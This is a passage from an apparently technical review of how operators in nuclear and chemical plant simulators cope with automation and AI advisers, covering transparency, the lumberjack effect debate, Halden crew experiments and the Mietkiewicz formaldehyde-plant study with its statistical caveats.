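A cheaper design switches the adviser on and off at random from one decision to the next, so that each person serves as their own comparison. But people who have the adviser half the time do not get as used to it as people who always have it. Applied to the figures above, Wang and Baiocchi's formula for growing automation bias implies that this design would understate the adviser's overall benefit by 8 percentage points in a long experiment. In small experiments, it can still give a more accurate estimate than the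 double wedge. In one set of their simulations, where agreement grew this strongly, the double wedge was more accurate only with about 175 participants or more.

A nuclear company could attempt a smaller study, since crews return to the simulator for regular retraining. It could introduce an adviser to different crews on different dates and test four groups, like those in the table, on a single later date. All members of a crew would have to start using the adviser together, because colleagues influence each other. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, or operators would be adapting to an update as well as to the adviser.

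A two-hour simulator session may include a failed sensor, an estimate and an unfamiliar fault, which is more than an operator might see in a year. Javaux's account predicts that operators will forget what they learned about these rare states over the following months, but a test on the day of the session cannot detect that.

### Questions about the adviser

Researchers normally use SAGAT, SACRI and SPAM to ask operators about the plant, but they can use the same methods to ask about the AI adviser. Three kinds of question would cover most of what an operator needs to know about the adviser. Each has a right answer that researchers can find in the software's log or by running a copy of the software, which is an advantage over questions about another person's reasoning.

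| Question | Example | How to find the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which data is it using? | Is the tank level on the screen measured or estimated? Would the diagnosis be the same without the flow reading? | Check the log; remove the reading and run the copy again |
| What will it report if a reading changes? | If the flow out of the tank doubled, which fault would be at the top of the list? | Change the plant in the simulator and feed the new readings to the copy |
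| Where is it likely to fail? | Would it identify a pump trip and a blocked filter that happened together? | Run the copy on many versions of that event and count its mistakes |

For the second kind of question, it is better to change something physical, such as the position of a valve, and let the simulator calculate all the readings. If only one reading is changed, the readings may describe a plant that could not exist, and the adviser's response would be of little interest. A failed sensor is the exception, because then only one reading changes.

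Paired questions about the plant and the adviser would show whether an operator distinguishes between them. In the earlier tank example, the adviser estimates the level from flow meters after the level sensor fails. A researcher could ask, "If the tank began to leak through its wall, what would happen to the water, and what would the screen show?" The water would fall, but the screen would stay at 60 per cent because the leak doesn't pass through the flow meters. An operator who answers "fall" to both questions understands the tank but not the adviser, while one who answers "stay the same" to both has relied on the screen instead of the physics of the tank.

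Questions that ask operators to predict when the adviser will fail must include events it handles well. Otherwise an operator who distrusts everything would get full marks. Researchers could describe 20 events, ten of which the adviser usually gets wrong, and score the answers with d′, counting a correctly predicted failure as a hit. An operator who predicts failure every time would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent, which shows no ability to tell the two kinds of event apart.

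The order of the questions matters because operators can learn from them. Asking whether the level is measured or estimated tells an operator that it could be an estimate. Researchers should therefore ask for predictions first, since these questions reveal less, and leave questions about data sources to the end of the last session. Some crews should go through the same transients without questions, to show whether the questions changed what the other crews did. Operators should answer separately, as they do with SACRI, because a crew in which only one member understands the adviser may be safe only when that person is on shift.

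Researchers would have to test these proposed questions before relying on them. They could teach one group of participants how the adviser works and another group only which buttons to press. If the questions measure understanding, the first group should score clearly higher. This test could use students and a simplified plant. A harder test would check whether the operators who score high are also the ones who reject wrong advice in a later transient. If they are not, the questions measure only knowledge that operators can state but do not apply.

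## Experiments with licensed nuclear crews and automation

The best evidence on how qualified operators cope with automation comes from a few experiments in which licensed crews ran full-scope nuclear simulators. Many took place at the Halden laboratory in Norway, and Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson have analysed much of the data. Nearly all of the automation was conventional, such as controllers that held levels steady, protection systems that shut equipment down, and software that worked through written procedures. Engineers had specified this behaviour in advance, whereas an AI adviser infers a cause from many readings and may infer the wrong one. The experiments therefore show how experienced crews keep track of what a machine is doing, but they seldom test how crews respond to a wrong diagnosis.

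### Making automation visible

One way to help a crew is to show them what the automation is doing, why, and within what limits. Human-factors researchers call this automation transparency. Engineers in some other fields use "transparency" to mean nearly the opposite. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of mobile communication networks, which are considered transparent if they work so well that users forget about them. They call this "seeing-through" transparency and the control-room kind "seeing-into" transparency. The hidden software on the 737 MAX was transparent only in the seeing-through sense. A supplier who promises a plant a transparent system could mean either kind.

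Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested seeing-into transparency in three experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, the displays revealed automation that works on individual parts of the plant. This included interlocks, which block actions that would be unsafe in the current conditions; controllers, which regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure; limitations, which keep the plant within its operating values; protections, which keep it within safety limits; and programs that switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

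An operator who cannot see these devices working may easily attribute their effects to something else. If a valve does not open on command, it may have jammed and need repair, or an interlock may be holding it shut, in which case the operator should look for the condition that triggered the interlock. The crew at Fukushima faced an extreme form of this problem, because they did not learn that a safety circuit had closed their valves until two lamps happened to come back on.

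In the first two experiments, transparency appeared to improve crews' performance, as its advocates expect, but in the third it did not. In that experiment, the automation carried out procedures and took control of plant operations, and the crew followed its work on dedicated displays that presented it as an agent with its own tasks.

The kind of automation and how it was displayed had changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered, though either could have. An operator can take in "blocked by interlock" at a glance, but following an agent through a procedure means tracking its current step, its aim and the conditions for its next step. A separate display also competes with the plant displays for attention. Transparency may also have had less to add because licensed operators already know what the procedures require. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should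 not assume the principle extends to agents.

An AI adviser would share features with both kinds of automation. In the earlier tank example, the word "estimated" beside the water level describes a single reading, much like the component-level information in the first two experiments. An explanation of why the adviser suspects the demineraliser and not a pump is more like the agent displays in the third. These experiments tested neither the label nor the explanation, but they give designers reasonable grounds to expect the label to help and much weaker grounds to expect the explanation to help.

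Military decision aids are closer to AI advisers, and the results there are mixed. The best-known model for them, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, defines levels of information that an agent should disclose to its user. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed attempts to validate it. More disclosure improved task performance in some cases, but in others performance did not follow the predicted pattern. One experiment found some of the expected gains in situation awareness, but they were small, and another found none. Designers had also interpreted the levels differently, so two displays at the same nominal level could show different information, and requiring "level 2 transparency" in a plant's contract would not determine what its operators see.

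It is also unclear how much an operator needs to understand about the software. Skraaning and colleagues set two requirements for highly automated plants. Comprehensibility means that operators find the automation's behaviour understandable and predictable. Traceability means that after a failure, the plant's owner and the regulator can establish how and why it happened. These requirements call for different depths of understanding. An operator using the tank adviser needs to know that the level is an estimate and that a leak through the tank wall would not change that estimate. An investigator would also want the sensor records, the software version and the calculation, most of which would only distract an operator during a transient.

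### The lumberjack effect

A designer can also try to keep operators informed by leaving more of the work to them. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting a machine does in place of the operator. With more automation, people did routine tasks better and reported less workload, but they were less aware of what was happening and did worse when the automation failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

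If the effect holds in control rooms, a more capable AI adviser would make ordinary transients easier to handle but its mistakes more dangerous. The evidence, however, came mostly from students doing simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise.

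Simple experiments also make it hard to form a mental model of the automation. The psychologist Loft, quoted in Skraaning and Jamieson's 2024 rejoinder to critics, observes that the automation in such experiments usually fails a fixed number of times at random. Participants can learn only how often it fails. In the aviation and defence settings Loft has observed, reliability depends on circumstances, and people learn to predict when they will have to step in. A student who cannot foresee a failure may therefore be at a disadvantage that an experienced operator would not have.

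Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed crews. They found that awareness rose with the degree of automation, while workload and performance in dealing with a failure did not measurably change. According to Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the data came from an experiment that other researchers ran at Halden in 2002 to study computerised procedures.

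Eight crews each worked with four versions of the procedures, one manual and three with increasing automation. For about the first half hour, they tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves, which operate the larger relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure software could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The crew could solve the problem by closing a block valve linked to the stuck one. Then a new disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or a pump trip, activated the relief system again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. Finally, the reactor tripped automatically, and the crew faced the same fault a third time.

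After each session, the operators rated how important certain plant measurements had been on a scale from 1 to 6. Experts had already listed the ones they considered important. The researchers measured awareness by how often the operators and experts agreed, and called this measure the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ).

| Measure | As automation increased | Statistical result |
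|---|---|---|
| Awareness (IPAQ) | Improved | F = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Operators' own ratings of being "out of the loop" | Worsened | F = 5.12, p below 0.01 |
| Response time, with two further scenarios added | No significant change | p = 0.78 |
| Task performance, with two further scenarios added | No significant change | p = 0.70 |

Skraaning and Jamieson say that the degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in awareness. The corresponding figure for the operators' ratings is 20 per cent, which makes the gain in awareness look larger than the operators' complaints. But the two figures come from different tests. Both are values of partial eta-squared, which is the share of variation that automation accounts for after setting aside the differences between operators. For a test that compares all four degrees of automation, the formula here is

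*partial η² = 3F ÷ (3F + 63)*

where F compares the variation between degrees of automation with the variation left over. This gives 0.20 for the ratings but only 0.11 for awareness. The 30 per cent comes from a narrower test, which looks only for a steady rise from one degree to the next. That is a legitimate test to run, but on the same footing the complaints were the stronger effect.

The 63 in the formula is 3 × 21, which fits an analysis of 22 individual operators rather than eight crews. Members of the same crew are not independent, so the result is less certain than its p-value implies.

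### What the critics objected to

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had worked on the original meta-analysis, so they were defending their own finding, but they admitted that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

Wickens and colleagues' objection about what had failed matters most for AI advisers. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as recommending a wrong step, but in the simulator a valve broke while the procedure software kept working. They find it plausible that when the software works properly, a higher degree of automation would give operators more help with a broken valve.

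Skraaning and Jamieson prefer a wider definition, in which automation fails whenever operators lose its support for any reason. The procedure software did fail by that definition, because it could not continue. But operators can fairly easily notice when software stops at a step, whereas they may not notice a wrong diagnosis, because it can look exactly like a right one. The experiment shows that these crews could still handle a broken valve with more automation, but it does not show how they would have handled false advice.

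Wickens and colleagues also doubted that IPAQ measures awareness. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The board operator at Texas City presumably knew that the level in the tower mattered, but he was badly wrong about what it was. Wickens and colleagues add that the questionnaire partly tests general knowledge of the plant. That is probably true, but the same operators worked with all four degrees of automation, so their general knowledge cannot explain why their scores rose. Automation may have left them more time to think about which readings mattered, but the questionnaire did not test whether they had those readings right.

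Endsley later objected that hindsight can affect answers to a questionnaire given at the end of a session. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout, so operators did not have to recall a single past event. They also explain that Halden researchers had earlier used eye tracking to measure how much attention operators paid to important parts of the displays. In two studies, this measure agreed moderately well with SACRI, a questionnaire about plant readings (correlations of about 0.5 in magnitude). Scoring the eye movements by hand took too long, so the researchers devised the end-of-session questionnaire, IPAQ, to capture some of the same information, but the correlations support only the eye-tracking measure.

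Another complaint was that eight crews might be too few to reveal an effect on performance. Skraaning and Jamieson point to a larger analysis, with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, that still found no effect. They put its statistical power at 0.94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size assumed in the calculation, if there was one. A large effect on performance is therefore unlikely, but the analysis could have missed a small one.

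Some crews discovered the block-valve solution, some tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the scenario. Those who had found the solution did not always apply it promptly the next time, when other problems were piling up. This behaviour gives some reason to doubt what Endsley also suspected, that crews would stop being surprised once they had seen the first stuck valve.

The objection about the operators' own ratings is harder to settle. The operators felt more out of touch as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect would lead us to expect. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that the operators may have been unfamiliar with the software, disliked it, or sensed what the experimenters hoped to hear. Some caution is justified, since airline pilots' self-ratings were a poor guide to what they understood. But those pilots mostly overrated their understanding, while these operators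 reported a problem that the questionnaire did not detect.

The last objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the first half of the trade-off. In a 2018 table, Jamieson and Skraaning had classified the lack of an effect on performance as a result about routine work, but the published study reported it as a result about failure. Routine performance and performance under failure are hard to separate in a session where the same fault keeps returning.

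Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall*, replied to all five objections and kept their conclusion. They argue persuasively that nobody has shown the lumberjack effect to be a general rule for licensed crews in realistic conditions. Their experiment gives much less support to the idea that automation makes crews more aware, because that finding rests on one unusual measure and a modest effect.

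Researchers also looked for an expected decline in operators' awareness or performance in a 2009 Halden experiment, in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power. The operators, who had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, stepped in when something failed. A process expert watched and pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of events. The researchers then looked for unusually poor awareness or performance, checked recordings and interviews, and narrowed the material down to 17 probable cases. After examining these more closely, they concluded that the expected decline had not occurred. However, the method picks out extreme cases, so it could have missed a slight loss of awareness that affected every crew.

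### Automated emergency procedures

An experiment on emergency procedures had a result much closer to the lumberjack effect. Tao, a nuclear engineer, compared paper, electronic and more highly automated computer-based procedures. With high automation, people performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell.

Tao's result seems to contradict the Halden experiment, where awareness rose and workload stayed the same, but much depends on who took part. Tao writes of "operators", but researchers in this field also use that word for students who play the role after some training, so without further detail the result is not evidence about licensed crews. A licensed operator who has practised an emergency procedure for years can follow the software's progress from memory, while someone who learned it that week may know only what is on the screen. Automation that skips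 or completes steps would remove much of the information the newer learner relies on.

The studies also differed in their tasks. Halden's crews spent the first half hour on a planned test, then returned repeatedly to a fault they had already seen. Emergency procedures, by contrast, involve steps that operators hardly ever carry out on a real plant. If automation completes those steps, operators lose a chance to notice an odd reading along the way. The simulated emergencies in the 1994 American study show how much this can matter, because the crews who coped best with an unusual leak were those who noticed things the procedures did not require them to check.

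In a French experiment from 2002, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and their awareness, workload and handling of failures did not change significantly. But the published statistics (F with 2 and 10 degrees of freedom) fit a sample of only six, which is far too few to rule out a loss of awareness. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the software. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators, so this experiment does not settle the question of expertise either.

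More recently, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) focused on workload, having people carry out a simulated emergency procedure on a computer at two levels of automation. Workload is worth measuring, but it is a poor substitute for awareness here. Both fell in Tao's experiment, so a designer who looked only at workload would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of awareness.

### Whether degrees of automation help designers

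Conflicting results like these led to a broader argument about whether the degree of automation is a useful idea. David Kaber, who had worked with Endsley on one of the standard scales, defends it. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts that individual experiments disagree and that existing models may describe operators in complex systems badly. He wants researchers to study more realistic situations and to divide automation into finer levels, which he expects to give better predictions. He argues that designers should keep the existing models until they have a replacement, because the models are handy and the best available.

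Jamieson and Skraaning reply that finer levels need far more data, which researchers have been waiting for since the 1950s. They quote a 1985 prediction that such data would probably never exist. They also argue against keeping a poor model until a better one arrives, because a designer who trusts it may build something less safe than a designer who knows that nobody has the answer.

They counted the findings of the four studies with non-students. Only one showed better routine performance with more automation, one showed worse performance, and none showed a change in awareness. This is weaker evidence against Kaber than it looks, because the count follows the meta-analysis in treating two conditions as different only if the difference was statistically significant. A study with few participants can easily be counted as showing no effect even if automation had one.

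Jamieson and Skraaning met a more basic difficulty when they returned to a 1998 Halden experiment. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. The researchers tried to confirm this sorting from the simulator's records. For example, they counted how often controllers, protections and automatic programs acted, and subtracted the times when an operator took over by hand. They also added up how long each was active. No formula reproduced the experts' judgement, and the researchers could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by choosing a suitable formula.

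A single number might not describe an AI adviser's degree of automation either. The Idaho prototype's degree of automation changes during a transient, as soon as the operator presses the "run" button.

People who work with automation also disagree about whether fixed levels of automation are useful. Kaber points out that the car industry has adopted a standard with six levels of driving automation. But several airlines wrote fixed levels into their rules and later abandoned them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fit a single scale from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect who had spent several meetings reviewing the standard scales asked whether anyone in the audience found them useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, but Jamieson, who was there, was surprised enough to stand up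 and check that he had understood.

Kaber and his critics both want realistic experiments, and neither side trusts the current predictions very far. They disagree about whether refining the levels-of-automation scale would help. The designer of an AI adviser would probably learn more by testing specific choices, such as whether the software names one cause or several, than by working out where the adviser falls on a general scale. Jamieson and Skraaning list similar questions from their own design work, such as whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to the automation, and whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or a single one that represents them all. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels of automation.

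### Idaho's operator support system

Idaho National Laboratory's Computerized Operator Support System is the closest thing to an AI adviser that licensed crews have tried in these experiments. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* describes it as a way to help operators maintain situation awareness and detect faults earlier than conventional control rooms allow. Its diagnosis software is based mainly on physical laws, so even the evidence from this system does not extend to an adviser that has learned from data.

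In 2015, Ulrich and colleagues planned to test how accurately the software diagnosed faults, whether operators trusted it and followed its recommendations, and how it affected their performance and situation awareness. They also planned experiments with a simplified plant. Together, these studies would have provided much of the evidence needed before installing an adviser in a plant.

*Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) describes a trial of the system by two licensed three-person crews from a large American power company. The researchers built the system into a full-scale simulator with touchscreen control boards, so they could compare the new arrangement with the plant's existing analogue panels. The new board covered the chemical and volume control system, which contained the leaking demineraliser in the earlier example. It had a large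 overview display and smaller touchscreens, while most of the safety indicators and controls stayed analogue.

The evaluation found problems of style, gave insight into how crews operate the plant, and raised points for designers to consider. These results are useful at this stage because a licensed operator can tell a designer within minutes that a symbol is confusing or a control is in the wrong place, and two crews may be enough to find the worst of these faults.

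Two crews are far too few to show how reliably operators would reject a bad diagnosis. Suppose the researchers had given both crews false advice and neither had followed it. By the calculation in the previous section, the largest share of crews that might still follow such advice would be

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.78*

so a plant could not rule out that 78 per cent of its crews would make the mistake. Nor do a crew's comments on a display reveal what its members believe about the software behind it. An operator who likes the layout may still assume that the system can name two leaks at once.

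### Failures crews have yet to face

Skraaning and Jamieson now think experiments have concentrated on the wrong failures. The simplest failure is a loss of function, as when a controller breaks. They are more interested in what they call systemic failures, in which the system as a whole fails even though each part may be working. For example, automation may act on data from a faulty sensor, hide a broken component by compensating for it, or meet conditions its designers never considered.

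Systemic failures are rare in experiments. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of automated driving research that matched 93 failure events to their categories. In 82 of these events, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used systemic failures. Jamieson also admits that automation has failed a fixed number of times at random in his own research, a weakness Loft described.

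Most of the ways an AI adviser could mislead a crew would be systemic. In the tank example, the software replaced the failed sensor's reading with an estimate, as its designers intended, but the level on the screen was still wrong. A crew that has practised only with software that stops or goes blank would have no experience of this kind of failure.

Halden researchers have begun testing how operators respond to systemic failures in simulated nuclear plants. They want to find out whether such failures cause crews real difficulty before looking for remedies. Designers of new reactors are considering more automation to save money, and *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) gives this as the reason for building a system to study it.

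The remedies may have to include training. Nuclear operators learn mainly by practising procedures, which can cover only failures that somebody foresaw. Skraaning and Jamieson suspect that crews would need to solve problems for themselves when automation fails in a way nobody anticipated, and they question whether present training prepares them for this.

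## Experiments with AI advice in simulated process plants

Licensed crews have hardly ever taken part in experiments with software that names a fault and recommends a setting. The most detailed evidence on such advice comes from a simulated chemical plant, where most of the operators were students. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, gave about half of them an AI adviser. Those who had it acted faster but scored lower on questions about the situation. Whether the lower scores reflect a poorer understanding of the plant depends on how the researchers asked and scored the questions.

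### The plant and its three faults

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. Each participant worked at three screens. One gave an overview of the plant, one showed a chosen section in detail, and one was a support panel with the alarm list and the written procedures. Participants with the adviser also had a suggestion box on the support panel.

Two of the faults affected the methanol tank. A pump draws methanol out, and nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure. If too little nitrogen flows in, the pressure drops, air can get in, and in the worst case the tank collapses.

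In the pressure-control fault, automatic control of the nitrogen flow fails, and the operator must set the flow by hand. In the nitrogen-supply fault, the main source of nitrogen fails, so adjusting its valve does not help. The operator must switch to a backup supply, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.

The cooling fault was the hardest. It occurs in the heat recovery section, sets off a flood of alarms, and can't be repaired from the control room. The operator calls a supervisor, who sends a field operator, and then has to keep the reactor from overheating until the session ends after 18 minutes.

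### How the adviser reaches a recommendation

The adviser's main component is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links plant readings, possible faults, the operator's options and their consequences. The diagram contains a copy of this network for each minute of the forecast. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built much of it from physical equations, such as the gas law that relates the amount of nitrogen in the tank to the pressure.

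To detect a fault, the software checks whether the readings fit together. For readings *e₁* to *eₙ*, it calculates

*conflict = ln [P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) ÷ P(e₁, …, eₙ)]*

The numerator is the probability of getting all these readings at once if they were unrelated. The denominator is the probability the model gives to the actual combination. A positive result means the readings fit together worse than unrelated readings would.

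Suppose, with invented figures, that the nitrogen control is on automatic 90 per cent of the time and the flow is low 10 per cent of the time, but the two coincide only 1 per cent of the time. When both occur together, the conflict is ln(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The software then adds a possible fault to the calculation, as if it were another reading. If the control valve fails 1 per cent of the time, and all three coincide 0.9 per cent of the time, the conflict becomes ln(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 ÷ 0.009) = ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3. A failed control valve would therefore explain the readings, and the software reports it.

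This method can identify only the faults in the diagram. Mietkiewicz and colleagues designed the model around the three faults in their experiment, so participants faced only faults that the adviser was built to handle. They built a separate, smaller model for the cooling fault because modelling the whole process was not feasible.

Once it has a diagnosis, the software compares the operator's options by their expected utility:

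*expected utility of an action = sum of (value of each outcome × its probability)*

For example, an explosion of the tank might count as a loss of about $1 million. Suppose that leaving the nitrogen on automatic carried a 5 per cent risk of a loss that size, and a manual flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour carried a 0.1 per cent risk. The expected losses would be $50,000 and $1,000, so the software would recommend the manual flow.

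The diagram covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps, so it can warn of trouble early. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which compares versions of this simulator with and without the suggestion box, the panel can show the cause of a coming failure before any alarm sounds.

The diagram works with ranges of values, but an operator who has to set a valve needs a single figure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues therefore added a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, and rewarded it for keeping the plant's readings close to their targets. In the pressure-control fault, the diagram recommends a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the agent refines this to 5.6.

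### Two changes an operator could miss

Mietkiewicz and colleagues regard the learned agent as a black box, so they use its recommended value only if it lies within the diagram's range. In the pressure-control fault, a recommendation of 7.5 would fall outside that range. The operator would then presumably see the range instead of the usual single figure, but the researchers mention no label that would explain why.

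This resembles a mode change that nobody commanded. An operator who knows about the rule could take the missing figure as a sign that two parts of the software disagree and that conditions may be unusual. Someone unaware of it might think any value from 4 to 7 would be equally good.

The rule also protects less than an operator might assume. Figures of 4.1 and 6.9 would both pass, though they could have quite different effects on the tank. The range depends on the diagnosis, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the software may check the agent's figure against the range for a different fault.

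In the nitrogen-supply fault, the software's diagnosis is wrong for a short time. Flow is low whether the automatic control or the supply has failed, so the software cannot distinguish the two at first and attributes the fault to the control valve. Ten seconds later, it re-evaluates the readings, finds that the flow is still too low, and changes its diagnosis to a failure of the primary supply. It then recommends switching to the backup and slowing the pump.

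Ten seconds is not long, and taking manual control of the valve too early does little harm. But an operator who read the suggestion box once and then turned to the tank display would still believe that the control valve had failed. They would expect the flow to rise when they adjusted the valve, and would have to work out for themselves why it didn't. Mietkiewicz and colleagues do not describe a warning in the box like the progress bar in the Idaho prototype.

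An operator who knew that the adviser tries one explanation and then checks it would wait a few seconds or look at the box again. This knowledge is part of a mental model of the adviser, but the researchers did not test whether participants had it. They also do not report whether the diagram ever overruled the agent during the experiment.

### Who took part

Of the 48 volunteers, 23 worked without the adviser and 25 with it. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, who knew something about such processes but had never worked in a control room. Participants without the adviser had to find and follow the on-screen procedures themselves. Those with the adviser could also use the procedures, but the suggestion box gave them a much shorter list of steps.

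These two groups appear to come from a larger experiment. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 people equally among four arrangements:

- paper procedures and alarms that all looked alike
- paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority
- on-screen procedures and coloured alarms
- on-screen procedures, coloured alarms and the AI adviser

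The workload table in the smaller study labels its groups G3 and G4, which matches the last two arrangements. However, 25 people had advice, not the 23 that the group size would suggest, so the overlap may not be exact.

Participants watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training. They then faced the faults in order of expected difficulty, for 15 to 18 minutes each. The cooling fault came last, when they had the most practice but were probably also the most tired. Everyone had the same order, so the order does not bias the comparison between people with and without advice. But it makes it hard to know whether advice helped less with the cooling fault because of the fault itself or because of its position.

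### Speed and success

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared how quickly 21 people from each group acted. They measured reaction time up to when the participant switched the relevant control from automatic to manual. They usually measured response time up to the main correction, such as setting the right flow.

| Fault | Measure | Without advice | With advice | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Reaction time | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
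| Pressure control | Response time | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | Reaction time | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply | Response time | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Cooling | Reaction time | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Cooling | Response time | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

Participants with advice reacted to both tank faults about three minutes sooner than those without it. Part of the reason must be that the adviser could warn them before the alarm sounded, when the others had less information. Reacting sooner was a benefit because the tank was losing pressure meanwhile, but it does not show that the participants worked out the problem faster.

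In the pressure-control fault, the average gain with advice was three minutes, but reaction times varied much more with advice (standard deviation 131 seconds) than without it (46 seconds). Some people probably followed the suggestion at once, while others overlooked it or waited for confirmation.

The researchers also graded overall performance, and participants with advice did better on the tank faults. For these faults, the grades depended on how quickly participants cleared the low-pressure alarm. The fastest quarter were graded "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the rest "poor", so half the participants would be graded "poor" even if all of them saved the tank.

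*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) also examined actual outcomes, using simulator logs from 87 people in the larger experiment. The two groups with on-screen procedures both had coloured alarms, so comparing them isolates the effect of the adviser. People with advice were again quicker to react to the tank faults and to restore the pressure. In the nitrogen-supply fault, they also set the pump more accurately and had less serious consequences, on a scale from a safe tank, through air getting in, to a shutdown or a collapse.

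But the share of participants who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly for any fault. This suggests that the adviser mainly helped participants regain control sooner, and that most would have done so without it. In a real plant, saving several minutes could still prevent damage if the operator had other problems to deal with.

Amazu and colleagues compared ten measures in the cooling fault, and only one differed significantly between people with and without advice. Those with advice acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018). If advice made no difference and the measures were independent, at least one of the ten would still have a p-value this low about 17 per cent of the time (1 − 0.982¹⁰). Acknowledging more alarms is also not clearly an improvement, since the operator may be clearing alarms that do not matter.

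In their 2025 analysis, Amazu and colleagues define response time for the cooling fault as survival time, meaning how long participants kept acting before the temperature spiked, so longer is better. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, participants with advice lasted 108 seconds less than those without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the adviser helped.

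The experiment could also have missed a real benefit. With two groups of 21, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

*√(16 ÷ 21) ≈ 0.87 standard deviations*

which is a large effect. People with advice reacted to the cooling fault 73 seconds sooner on average, and a larger study might have confirmed that gain.

Coloured alarms, a much simpler aid, seem to have helped more with the cooling fault. Among people with paper procedures, those with coloured alarms were less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than those whose alarms all looked alike (p = 0.034), and they kept it under control for longer. However, they adjusted the cooling less accurately, and the p-value is again from one of many comparisons. Still, an operator facing dozens of alarms may need help choosing among them before any recommendation is useful.

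Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest keeping the adviser for times when operators are too pressed to use the ordinary procedures. Their results support this only in part. The adviser saved time during the tank faults, which put operators under time pressure. Its benefit is uncertain for the cooling fault, where the flood of alarms was closest to the overload that the researchers give as the reason for building such systems.

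### Workload and heart rate

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Neither the overall index nor five of the six ratings differed significantly between the groups, although the abstract claims that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload.

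Of the six ratings, only frustration was lower with advice (p = 0.02). If the ratings were independent and advice affected none of them, at least one would have a p-value that low about 11 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁶). Lower frustration is plausible, since a short list of steps is easier to use than a long procedure, but it doesn't show that operators had less to do or think about.

The researchers also cite heart rate, which was generally lower in the group with advice. They had usable data from 14 people without advice and 17 with it. The difference was at the usual threshold for significance in one statistical test (p = 0.05) but did not reach it in another that makes fewer assumptions about the data (p = 0.09). Skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity, which changes with sweating, did not differ significantly between the groups.

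Resting heart rates vary widely between people, and the researchers acknowledge that they analysed the raw figures without adjusting for this. If the group with advice happened to include a few more people with naturally low heart rates, the result would look the same. A better test would compare each participant's heart rate during the fault with their own rate beforehand.

### What the awareness questions measured

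The groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten items of SART, the self-rating questionnaire, but the group with advice scored significantly lower on SPAM. The advice may have made participants less aware of the situation without their realising it, but this assumes that SPAM scores are a good measure of what they knew.

SPAM normally times the answers, but here the researchers judged their quality. A researcher asked three questions during each fault, usually in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes. The participant answered aloud, and the researchers scored the answer from 1 (very low awareness) to 5 (high awareness). Amazu and colleagues do not describe a list of correct answers or a check against the simulator's records, so the scores depend on the researchers' judgement.

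The researchers could probably tell which participants had used the adviser, because those participants would mention it in their answers. A scorer might give a low mark to someone who cited the adviser's suggestion as the reason for expecting the pressure to rise, even if that person also understood the physics. The comparison would have been more convincing if independent scorers had worked from transcripts with references to the adviser removed.

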